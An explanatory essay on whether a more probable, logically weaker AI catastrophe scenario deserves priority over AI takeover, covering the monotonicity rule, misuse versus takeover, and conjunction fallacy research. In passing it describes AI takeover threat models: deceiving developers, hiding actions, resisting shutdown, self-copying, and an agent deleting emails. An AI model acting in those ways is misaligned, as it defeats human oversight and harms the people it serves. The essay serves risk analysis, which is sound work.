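# Does the greater probability of a weaker threat scenario justify prioritizing it?

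## The question and the probability rule behind it

In risk analysis, a scenario is a description of how things could go wrong. "An AI system causes a catastrophe while pursuing goals of its own" assumes more than "AI causes a catastrophe" because it specifies the cause, so fewer possible futures fit it. The scenario that assumes less is logically weaker, meaning that it happens whenever the stronger one does. AI companies, governments and charitable funders have limited money and staff for preventing harm from AI, and some writers think these should go to the weaker scenario first.

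The simplest argument for working on the weaker scenario (B) before the stronger one (A) is that A implies B, so B is at least as probable as A.

The second step is a theorem, but the third needs further premises, mostly about the world rather than probability, that people who make the argument often leave unstated.

### Scenarios, threat models and degrees of belief

Even a detailed scenario covers many different courses of events. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of a "pipe break", a category that includes breaks of different kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Analysts use such categories because adding details to each scenario would make the number of scenarios unmanageable and might add nothing useful, as Paté-Cornell (2025) explains in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry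 *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true, and a scenario is likewise the set of all the ways it could come true.

A threat model is a scenario that specifies who or what does the harm, by what means and under what conditions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to pathways that usually include an adversary who means to do harm, such as a cyber criminal or a terrorist organization. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks its scenarios down into an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). Writers on AI safety often use the term more loosely. The LessWrong forum's page *Threat models* defines one as a story of how a particular risk plays out. It also gives the researcher Rohin Shah's ideal version, which combines accounts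 of how people come to build artificial general intelligence and how it then leads to existential catastrophe. The looser use suits the comparison of A with B because A doesn't require a malicious human.

"Probability" here means a degree of belief, because nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice among large AI developers, notes that estimates of these risks are mostly qualitative and that any numbers often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of confidence, and they call the study of probability in this sense "the science of handling the lack of data".

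They also show how to give a degree of belief a definite meaning. Suppose a person draws one coupon, blindfolded, from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence that person has that the number will be 632 or lower. The person can use the same scale for a horse race or for an event that has never happened.

Degrees of belief must still be consistent with one another. The usual requirements come from the axioms of the Soviet mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov, whose 1933 monograph Psillos and Stergiou (2024) discuss in *Probability and Induction*. Two are enough here. The first, non-negativity, is that no probability is below zero. The second, additivity, is that if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

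### The monotonicity rule

Suppose a serious AI catastrophe by any route (B) has a probability of 20%, and one caused by an AI system pursuing its own goals (A) has a probability of 5%. These figures are invented for illustration.

Every case of A is also a case of B because the description of A includes the catastrophe. This would not be true if A were only "humans lose control of an AI system." As the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic, and AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control, so neither of those scenarios contains the other.

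The remainder consists of the cases of B in which A does not happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists several routes to catastrophe that would contribute cases to it: harmful human use of AI, organizational failure, and deployment under competitive pressure. But if competition pushes a company into releasing a system too early, and the system then causes a catastrophe in pursuit of its own goals, the case belongs to A. The remainder also includes routes that nobody has thought of yet, for which Kaplan and Garrick add an "other" category to their list of scenarios.

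Every case of B is either a case of A or a case of the remainder, and no case is both. Additivity gives the first line of the proof and non-negativity the second:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A)

P(B without A) ≥ 0, so P(B) ≥ P(A)

This is the monotonicity rule, under which P(B) is at least P(A) whenever A implies B. In the example, the 20% probability of B is the 5% probability of A plus the 15% probability of B without A. In the basket, A is a draw of 50 or lower, B is a draw of 200 or lower, and B without A is a draw from 51 to 200. A implies B because every draw of 50 or lower is also a draw of 200 or lower.

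A person whose beliefs break the rule is open to a set of bets that lose money for certain. *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the general form of this argument, which assumes that someone with a degree of belief of, say, 0.2 in a claim should be willing to pay $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Suppose somebody has the example backwards and gives A 20% and B only 5%, and so gives 95% to B's not happening. That person will pay $20 for a ticket on A and $95 for a ticket on "no B", or $115 in all. The tickets cannot both win, because A brings B with it. The person gets back $100 at most, and is at least $15 poorer however things turn out. (The argument has critics. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may reasonably refuse a good bet, so belief and willingness to bet can come apart. The two-line proof needs no bets.)

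People's estimates do not always appear to follow the theorem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which one question asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. For the same outcome from "future AI advances" in general, the median was only 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). 661 people answered the first question and 1,321 answered the second, so the medians describe different sets of respondents. They therefore do not show that any one researcher committed the conjunction fallacy, which is the error of judging a detailed scenario more probable than a general one that contains it.

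The rule does not determine the difference between P(B) and P(A). They are equal if the remainder has probability zero. The rule holds if A has a probability of 19% and B 20%, just as it does for 5% and 20%. The 15% remainder in the example is an assumption that cannot be derived from logic alone.

### Three meanings of "weaker"

The proof requires only that every case of A is also a case of B. People also call threats "weaker" for other reasons, but those reasons alone don't make the proof apply.

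A threat scenario can be weaker, first, because it assumes less. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a scenario with six premises, all of which must hold by 2070. The first is that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Later premises include the difficulty of building such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways and, finally, a disempowerment of humanity that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability of the whole scenario at about 5%, which matches the figure for A above only by coincidence. Removing the 2070 deadline makes the scenario weaker. Every catastrophe that fits the original scenario also fits the undated one, so anyone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% must give the undated scenario a probability of at least 5%.

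Deleting a condition weakens a scenario, and so does adding an alternative. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* states that a disaster requiring several conditions together is at most as probable as any one of them, while a disaster that any of several conditions would bring about is at least as probable as each. One scenario is weaker than another if it includes all of the other's cases, and counting the "ands" in each doesn't settle this. The forum post *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that one can write any event with as many "ands" and "ors" as one likes. A scenario stated in two clauses may well assume more than a scenario stated in six.

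A threat can also be weaker in the sense that the adversary is less capable. The Frontier Model Forum's survey mentions two possibilities that developers might examine: AI that helps people of low or moderate skill to develop known chemical weapons, and AI that helps highly skilled people to develop novel biological ones. Neither kind of attack is a special case of the other, so the monotonicity rule does not apply to the pair. Unskilled attackers may be far more numerous, which would raise the probability of the first kind, but they are also more likely to fail, which would lower it. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger. The rule does apply if the threats are reworded as "an attacker of any skill succeeds" and "a highly skilled attacker succeeds", since the first includes the second. But the first is then more probable because it assumes less about the attacker and so includes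 experts as well.

Finally, people call a threat weaker when it does less damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, sort cases of lost control over AI by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult but possible. "Strict" loss of control means the extinction of humanity. The definition of deviation excludes extinction, so an extinction is not a deviation with further conditions added. Deviations may well be much more common than extinctions, but that is a judgement about AI systems and the people who run them, and it does not follow from the monotonicity rule.

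Kaplan and Garrick draw a curve of the probability that damage will reach at least a given size. The curve can never rise as the size grows, because every accident with at least 1,000 deaths is also an accident with at least 100. This depends on the words "at least", because an accident with between 100 and 1,000 deaths could be more or less probable than a larger one.

### From a belief to a priority

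The monotonicity rule compares two beliefs, whereas setting a priority means comparing actions, such as spending next year's budget on one threat or the other. Paté-Cornell argues that a risk analysis should rest on facts and be independent of the decision maker's preferences, while the decision itself also has to take into account the decision maker's attitude to risk. The analysis also has to cover more than probability. Kaplan and Garrick define risk by a table with columns for the scenario, its probability and its consequences, and "B is at least as probable as A" constrains only the probability column.

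Why, then, does the step from "more probable" to "first" feel so natural? Perhaps because it is sound for bets. Every ticket in the betting argument pays $100, and if two tickets cost the same and pay the same, the one more likely to win is never the worse buy. The argument for working on B first treats a year of effort as a ticket of this kind. For that to be right, four things have to hold:

- Severity, meaning how much is lost if the scenario happens, must be equal, because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) puts it, an event of low probability but very high severity "can be just as worrying".
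- Tractability, the share of a threat that a given amount of extra effort removes, must be equal, because effort achieves nothing against a probable threat that no one knows how to reduce.
- Counterfactual impact, the difference an effort makes compared with what would have happened without it, must be equal, because other people may be about to do the same work anyway.
- The two threats must have no shared defences, in the sense that work aimed at A does nothing to reduce the remainder, because any such benefit would count in favour of working on A and P(A) leaves it out.

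If all four hold, the inference is valid. If a year of work removes a tenth of whichever threat it targets, a year spent on B lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, compared with half a point for a year spent on A. This assumes that work on B cuts every route to catastrophe, including A, by the same share. In practice, a team that decides to leave A for later may end up working only on the remainder of B. In the example, that would still achieve more than working on A, removing 1.5 points rather than 0.5. But if A had a probability of 19% and the remainder 1%, a year of work would remove 1.9 points if spent on A and only 0.1 if spent on the remainder, even though B would still be the more probable scenario.

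## Whether one scenario really contains the other

Nobody can work on the weaker scenario B rather than the stronger scenario A when B contains A, because preventing a case of A also prevents a case of B. A fire department would have the same difficulty following an order to prevent fires rather than electrical fires.

People who talk this way probably have one of two plans in mind. They may want measures that work against every route to catastrophe, including AI systems that pursue their own goals. The choice between broad and narrow measures then depends on how well each kind works. Or they may want to leave A alone and work on the other routes. In that case, the right probability to compare with P(A) is that of B without A, not P(B).

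### A against the remainder

The monotonicity rule does not rank A and the remainder, because neither implies the other. The running example gives A 5% and the remainder 15%. In a second set of figures, also invented, A is the larger part:

| | P(B) | P(A) | P(B without A) | Share of B that is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 20% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Second set | 20% | 15% | 5% | 75% |

B is more probable than A in both rows, as the rule requires. But in the second row, a team that switches from A to the remainder is switching to the less probable threat.

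The remainder has probability P(B) − P(A), so it is more probable than A when P(A) is less than half of P(B). The comparison therefore depends on whether a serious AI catastrophe, if one happens, is more likely than not to be caused by an AI system pursuing its own goals. Two people can agree that B has a probability of 20% and still disagree about this. They may disagree, for instance, about whether advanced AI systems that fail will be pursuing goals coherently or just malfunctioning.

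To estimate the share, an analyst has to sort the cases of B without counting any twice. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do this for a narrower scenario, in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether by states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. Every case fits at least one of the five resulting categories, and assigning each case to the first category that fits removes the overlaps.

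The order of the categories affects the totals. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional killing, robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining humans starve. If the robots were pursuing goals of their own, this would be a case of A. But it counts as "unintentional" because that category comes first, while "AI itself" comes last and covers only what the other four leave out. Anyone comparing A with the remainder has to ask about the AI's goals first. Critch and Tsimerman also point out that human survival requires preventing all five kinds of event. That is true by definition and gives no reason to begin with any particular one.

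### When people supply the planning

Some arguments for attending to a weaker scenario start with one that contains A and end with one that doesn't. One of them begins with Carlsmith's scenario, in which the dangerous AI systems have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering and persuasion (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives (agentic planning). And they have a reasonably accurate picture of what would follow from gaining power over humans (strategic awareness). The argument then runs as follows:

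1. Planning and strategic awareness don't have to be in the AI system, because people have both.
2. A person or organization that wants power could direct a highly capable system that has neither. An intelligence agency might use one to infiltrate foreign governments and manipulate public opinion, while its staff decided when to act and when to hide.
3. So an existential catastrophe is possible once advanced capability exists anywhere in a combination of people and AI, whether or not the AI itself can plan.
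4. This requires less of the AI than Carlsmith's scenario does.
5. A catastrophe directed by humans is therefore easier to bring about and likely to come sooner, and it deserves more attention in the near term.

The conclusion is a moderate one. It allows for work on both threats and suggests only that the balance might shift towards misuse.

Step 3 describes a scenario that contains Carlsmith's. If an AI system has all three properties, then advanced capability exists somewhere in the combination of people and AI. The monotonicity rule therefore applies, and the scenario in step 3 is at least as probable as an AI takeover. Step 5 doesn't contain Carlsmith's scenario, because it covers only catastrophes that people direct, and a takeover that no human wanted is not human misuse. Either misuse or takeover could make up the larger part of the broad scenario in step 3.

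The shift is easy to miss because "without agency" can mean either that the AI may or may not have agency, which drops a condition, or that it has none, which replaces the condition with its opposite. A job that doesn't require a degree is open to more people than one that does, but a job reserved for people without degrees may be open to fewer.

Suppose takeover and misuse are the only routes to catastrophe, with probabilities of 15% and 5%, the second set of figures above. The first four steps could all be true. The scenario in step 3 would have a probability of 20%, which is higher than that of takeover, but misuse would still be only a third as probable as takeover.

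The kind of system that misuse requires, AI with advanced capability, must arrive no later than AI that also has advanced planning and awareness. But misuse also requires somebody who wants that much power, has access to the system, can guide it through every critical decision and can keep the project hidden. The argument includes no probability for any of these conditions.

It does reply to the objection that people and AI together have all three properties, so that the example fits Carlsmith's thesis. Part of the reply is that human attention limits how many AI systems one person can direct, whereas autonomous systems face no such limit. That is a good reason to treat misuse and takeover as different threats. It is also a reason to think misuse is harder to carry out on a catastrophic scale, which weakens step 5.

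Misuse even requires the AI to serve its user's aims, which takeover does not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a misuse catastrophe seems to depend on AI that is sufficiently aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its designers or users want. Would-be dictators can't carry out a long plan through a system that doesn't reliably act on their aims. The paper is about AI that has goals and surpasses humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, but a simpler tool would also have to do what its user wanted many times in a row.

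They conclude that, other things being equal, better alignment makes takeover less likely and misuse more likely. For example, training a model to be helpful also makes it more helpful to people with dangerous aims. The two threats aren't strictly exclusive, because a partly aligned system might be obedient enough for one catastrophic act of misuse and still be capable of a takeover. But the probabilities of rival scenarios can move in opposite directions without limit, so the probability of misuse might fall to nearly zero while that of takeover rose. When scenarios are nested, P(B) can never fall below P(A).

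The case for urgency depends on a further premise, that advanced capability will arrive well before AI can plan on its own. If it does, there will be a period in which misuse is possible and takeover is not. That period may be short. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would still have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before a doomsday was possible, but there have been recent examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. (Whether work against takeover would also prevent misuse is a question about defences, and containment doesn't answer it.)

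### Less capable AI and less competent people

A scenario can also require less of the AI by assuming that people will respond badly to it. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) calls for more study of such cases ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). Its author thinks that well-known takeover stories set a brilliant AI against a fairly competent civilization because the writers want to persuade sceptics. The essay is instead about the possibility that a moderately intelligent AI could cause catastrophic harm in a civilization that handles new technological threats badly.

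In the essay's examples, a government orders an AI company to turn off its safety filters to stay competitive, and companies skip alignment techniques that would add 2% to costs. People openly help misaligned AI systems because they find it exciting or profitable, and some of these people work with the systems on a supervirus. The research is slow and partly public, and nobody with the power to stop it does.

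The evidence consists of real blunders. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the sign of a model's reward, so training pushed the model towards the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only when the training run was over. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it deleting messages. Such incidents show that expert organizations make elementary mistakes. The supervirus story assumes that a whole society would keep making them while a lethal danger visibly grew, and the incidents are weaker evidence for that.

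The author argues for more study of low-competence scenarios because they are not negligibly improbable and hardly anyone has explored them. The author does not claim that they deserve priority because they are more probable, and concedes that high-competence scenarios "may easily be more likely". In a closing note, the author also insists that the threat from superintelligence is real.

Neither scenario contains the other, so a defender of the author can't use containment to argue that the low-competence scenario is more probable. That scenario does assume less about AI, since a world that has built superintelligence has also reached moderately capable AI. But it assumes more about people, because it requires that humanity would lose even to a moderately capable AI. A society that weak would presumably also lose to a superintelligence with the same aims, whereas a society that would lose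 to a superintelligence might easily stop anything less. If a superintelligence defeated a well-run society, that would be a case of the superintelligence scenario but not of the low-competence one.

Either catastrophe could be more probable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that moderately capable AI with bad goals has a 90% chance of appearing and, if it appears, a 10% chance of defeating humanity, while for superintelligent AI with bad goals the chances are 50% and 40%. The probability of catastrophe is then 9% from moderately capable AI and 20% from superintelligent AI. If people are less competent than this assumes, and moderately capable AI would have a 30% chance of defeating them, the first figure rises to 27% and becomes the larger of the two. Estimates of human competence vary widely, and one commenter on the essay suggests that this variation may account for much of the disagreement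 between optimists and pessimists about alignment.

Many of the low-competence cases also belong to A, because the AI systems in them have bad goals of their own. The essay is not an argument for moving effort from A to the remainder.

Another commenter objects that a disaster big enough to kill everyone is much less likely without superintelligence. AI research depends on a lot of things working, so a clumsier AI might wreck the chip factories or laboratories and leave survivors who could no longer develop AI on a large scale.

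Research at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, supports this objection. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They judged that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not be enough. A combination of engineered pathogens might be, and so might a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help, hide its actions, and be able to keep operating without humans.

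An incompetent society would make some of this easier, because an AI system doesn't have to persuade people who volunteer or hide from institutions that ignore warnings. But it would still need the objective and have to operate after society collapsed. So the objection is strong against low-competence extinction but much weaker against low-competence catastrophe. A disaster that killed a large part of humanity and ended computer chip production would be a case of B.

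*Slopworld 2035*, a short story with a long commentary, is about AI that is less intelligent than people. Companies replace their experts with chatbots, politicians who have invested in AI remove regulations, and an AI early-warning system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. The story belongs to the remainder because none of its AI systems has hostile goals. The commentary points out that even a perfectly friendly AI could get people killed by doing its job badly.

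Its author counts "much lower AI capabilities" as a reason the story is more likely than conventional doom scenarios, but still considers it very unlikely. The AI would have to be better than it was at the time of writing, and many social conditions would also have to hold. People would have to be far more receptive to the AI, and a few rich people would need enough power to resist democratic opposition, because otherwise a public backlash would probably lead to regulation. The author thinks conventional scenarios are even less likely, but that judgement depends on doubts about superintelligence and would not persuade a reader who expects it soon.

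### Weakening a scenario until it is certain

Even when one scenario really does contain another, its greater probability is not enough to justify prioritizing it. B contains A, but "a serious catastrophe from any technology" contains B, and "a serious catastrophe from any cause" contains that. "Something goes badly wrong somewhere this century" is weaker still and nearly certain. The weakest scenario is "either there is a catastrophe or there isn't", which has a probability of 100%. If greater probability were enough, each of these would deserve effort before the one it contains, and the top priority would be a scenario that would not help anyone decide what to do.

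A defender of the inference could reply that only serious catastrophes count. This excludes the silliest scenarios, but "a serious catastrophe from any cause" still qualifies, and a team that followed the rule would have to prioritize that over AI. The defender could instead count only scenarios that are specific enough to act on. This is sensible, but a defender who uses a scenario's usefulness for action to limit how far it can be weakened can't ignore that usefulness when comparing A with B.

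*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) shows how a plausible scenario can become too general to guide anyone. It describes the kind of AI catastrophe its author considers most typical. Rapid progress puts companies, governments and armed forces under pressure, institutions fail to coordinate, and at least one of several dangers becomes real: a war, misuse by a single actor, a seizure of power by a company or a country, or a rogue AI. Since any of these dangers would be enough, the scenario is easier to believe than a story that depends on one of them. But the author finds it unsatisfying because it "makes it really unclear what to work on." A single component that mattered much more than the others would give people something to work back from.

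The philosopher Karl Popper found a similar conflict in science. He rejected the idea that the more probable of two theories is the better one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. A theory with more informative content can be wrong in more ways, so it is less probable. Popper thought scientists should want the content anyway, because it lets them make more predictions and test the theory more severely.

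Popper measured a statement's content by its improbability. By that measure, A, at 5%, has more content than B, at 20%, and "either there is a catastrophe or there isn't" has none. The extra content helps with planning. A government that knows only that B is possible knows that AI might be involved in something terrible. If it is worried about A, it can also look for AI systems that conceal their actions or resist being shut down. With a full threat model, it can decide which systems to examine and what to test them for.

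Popper's preference for improbable theories only partly applies to threat planning. A scientist can test a bold theory and drop it if it fails, but someone who prepares in great detail for one catastrophe may find out too late that a different one was coming. Planners can also add details to a scenario until it has hardly any chance of happening, whereas Popper was interested in improbable statements that come close to the truth. He gives a good argument against always choosing the more probable scenario, but it doesn't follow that planners should choose the less probable one.

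### What a general scenario is good for

A specific scenario can't be more probable than the general one that contains it. Someone who is convinced that serious AI catastrophes of every kind have a total probability of 1% must give A no more than 1%, however vivid the takeover story is. P(B) is also the natural figure for comparing AI with pandemics or nuclear war, because adding up separate estimates for takeover, misuse and accidents could count some cases twice and leave others out.

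Thinking about the general scenario can also reveal gaps in a list of threats. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* warns that forecasts built as a chain of claims, such as Carlsmith's, can miss important dangers. It ranks possible catastrophes by how embarrassing it would be to let them happen, starting with a terrorist attack by people who get scientific help from a leaked or poorly protected AI model. Its author points out that people sometimes fail to solve easy problems on the first try. If one person's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, the mistake has to be obvious to everyone who could make it. The ranking is not a recommended order of work, and the author suggests that alignment researchers have a concrete scenario in mind for what they are trying to prevent.

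A general scenario provides enough detail for some decisions. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that heat the planet most and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would lower the risk of extinction from AI or any other cause. *Catastrophe through Chaos* expresses doubts about what to work on, but it still offers some practical advice. If AI advances as fast as the scenario assumes, it argues, there is no time for projects that take long to produce results, and more people should choose work with a clear route to results within a year. That advice would be the same whether the catastrophe turned out to be a war, a pandemic or a rogue AI.

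## How people misjudge the probability of detailed and general scenarios

Under the monotonicity rule, a scenario can't be more probable than a more general one that it implies, but the rule doesn't determine how probable either one is. People mostly judge that by intuition, and a story about an AI system that hides its aims and then seizes power can feel more probable than the statement that AI causes a catastrophe. Psychologists have studied this error since the 1970s. They have also found that listing ways an outcome could happen can raise people's estimates of its probability, and that people give too little weight to whatever the list leaves out.

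### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an imaginary woman named Linda to 142 students. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students chose which of two statements was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

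Tversky and Kahneman attribute this error to people judging probability by representativeness, meaning how well a case fits their mental picture of a person or category. Linda sounds like a feminist and not at all like a bank teller. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the fit, even though it excludes the cases where she is a bank teller but not a feminist. When the researchers left out the sketch and said only that Linda was a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

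How representative a trait seems is often a fair guide to how common it is, but a less common trait can seem more representative. Most of the Stanford students in one group said that weighing between 124 and 125 pounds was more representative of a female Stanford student than weighing more than 135. Most of another group said, correctly, that more of these women weighed over 135.

The error persisted despite several attempts to remove it. When the researchers reworded the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When students chose which statement to bet on for $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. The error was less common among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% of whom made it on a rating-scale version. Expertise in the subject helped less.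 In 91% of cases, practising physicians ranked a typical symptom together with an unusual one as more probable than the unusual one alone.

### Forecasts with a cause attached

Tversky and Kahneman also tested political forecasts, which resemble AI scenarios more than personality sketches do. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

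No forecaster saw both questions, so none knowingly ranked the detailed event above the general one. This makes the experiment closer to ordinary life than the Linda problem, because people who read a frightening scenario seldom see the more general version alongside it.

An invasion of Poland would be a good reason to break off diplomatic relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people more naturally judge how likely the effect is given the cause than how likely both are, and that the first probability, which is higher, then raises their estimate for the pair. A reader of a story about an AI takeover could make the same mistake. The takeover may well be likely once an AI system has copied itself onto thousands of computers and deceived its developers, but the probability of the whole story also depends on how likely those two steps are.

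In Istanbul, the detailed estimate was more than three times the general one. The monotonicity rule requires the general estimate to be at least as high as the detailed one, so the ratio between them was off by at least that factor. If invasions would account for only half of all diplomatic breaks, the general event should be twice as probable as the detailed one, and the ratio was off by a factor of almost seven.

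The LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the result to futurists and invites readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows the same pattern as the Istanbul experiment, since the median probability was higher for a catastrophe caused by loss of control of AI than for the same catastrophe caused by AI in general. Naming a cause may have raised the estimate, but the groups that answered the two questions may also have differed.

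### Did people misunderstand the question?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long disputed the interpretation of these experiments. Gigerenzer (1991) argues, partly on philosophical grounds, that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. On a strict frequency view, probabilities apply only to repeated events, and whether Linda is a bank teller is a single fact about one person. But this argument does not help someone who wants to prioritize B over A because B is more probable. There is no long series of AI catastrophes either, so if single events have no probabilities, comparing the probabilities of A and B is meaningless.

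People reason better about probability when they count cases, as Tversky and Kahneman found. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this error, and 11% did when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

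An analyst can borrow this method by imagining 100 possible futures, with a serious AI catastrophe in 20 of them and an AI system pursuing its own goals as the cause in 5 of those 20. This makes it hard to assign more futures to the detailed scenario than to the general one. But the futures are imaginary, so counting them doesn't make the estimates of 5 and 20 any better founded.

People may also understand the words differently from the experimenters. A student who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might take it to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. "Probable" might mean something like "plausible" to them, and people sometimes use "and" where a logician would use "or". The physicians probably didn't misread their question in the first of these ways, since 60 of the 62 who were asked said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too. But someone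 who sees "AI catastrophe" next to "AI takeover" could easily take it to mean a catastrophe of some other kind. If they rated takeover higher, they would be comparing takeover with catastrophes of other kinds, and the monotonicity rule allows either to be more probable.

People may also be choosing the answer that tells the listener the most. If somebody asks what Linda is doing these days, "she's a bank teller, and active in the feminist movement" is a better guess than "she's a bank teller", because it conveys much more and is only slightly less likely to be true. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this preference could make the fallacy harder to avoid, but doubt that it is the whole explanation, because people also make the error with numerical estimates and bets, where an informative answer has no advantage. The preference does suggest why detailed scenarios circulate so well. An editor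 may publish the most informative forecast, which isn't necessarily the most probable.

Gigerenzer's collaborator Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman later ran experiments together to settle the dispute about wording, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published mixed results in 2001. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the work with 1,032 participants. Each estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The average was 10 for "bank tellers", 19 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 20 for "bank tellers and are feminists", a wording that rules out reading "and" as "or". Neither counting cases nor clearer wording removed the effect. Counting may have helped these participants less than it helped the students in the heart attack problem because they had no second description to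 compare with the first.

The same participants also judged James, a man who had a bohemian upbringing and dropped out of college. They estimated that 18 of 100 people like James were Republicans and that 15 were Republicans and artists. These estimates are consistent with the monotonicity rule, and the researchers describe the result as a likely failure to replicate the earlier finding. Adding a detail that fits the person therefore doesn't always raise the estimate.

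In the experiments reported in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, mild incentives made violations significantly less common than in the original study, and letting people consult one another, especially in groups of three, reduced them dramatically. According to *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, the effect still has no generally accepted explanation. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the 85% figure is not an estimate of how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

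The effect is real, but it doesn't necessarily make every detailed scenario seem more probable. A team of analysts who compare their estimates of A and B is probably much less susceptible to it than someone reading a takeover story alone.

### Listing the ways something could happen

People can overestimate the probability of a general scenario, as they do with the detailed one in the Linda problem. A general scenario can also come with details, in the form of a list of the ways it could happen.

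Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula. When a person judges whether F or its alternative G is true, the judged probability of F is

s(F) / (s(F) + s(G))

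where s, the "support", is how strong the evidence for each description seems to that person. The theory's main assumption is that a description without a list, such as "homicide", generally gets no more support than one that lists the possibilities, such as "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". The list in turn gets no more than the combined support of its parts when people judge them separately. Listing can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, and it draws attention to ones they already knew.

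Suppose a person who considers takeover, misuse and accident separately gives each a support of 1, and gives no catastrophe a support of 12 (these figures are invented). Adding up the three routes gives catastrophe a probability of 3/15, or 20%. If asked only about "an AI catastrophe", the same person, having learned nothing new about AI, may think of the routes hazily and give them half as much support in total. The probability is then 1.5/13.5, or about 11%.

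Physicians also give a set of possibilities a higher total probability when more of them are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, told 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50% on average. The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The first group gave gastroenteritis a probability of 31%, and the second gave it 16%. *Medicine in words and numbers* found the same kind of difference in three other diagnostic cases.

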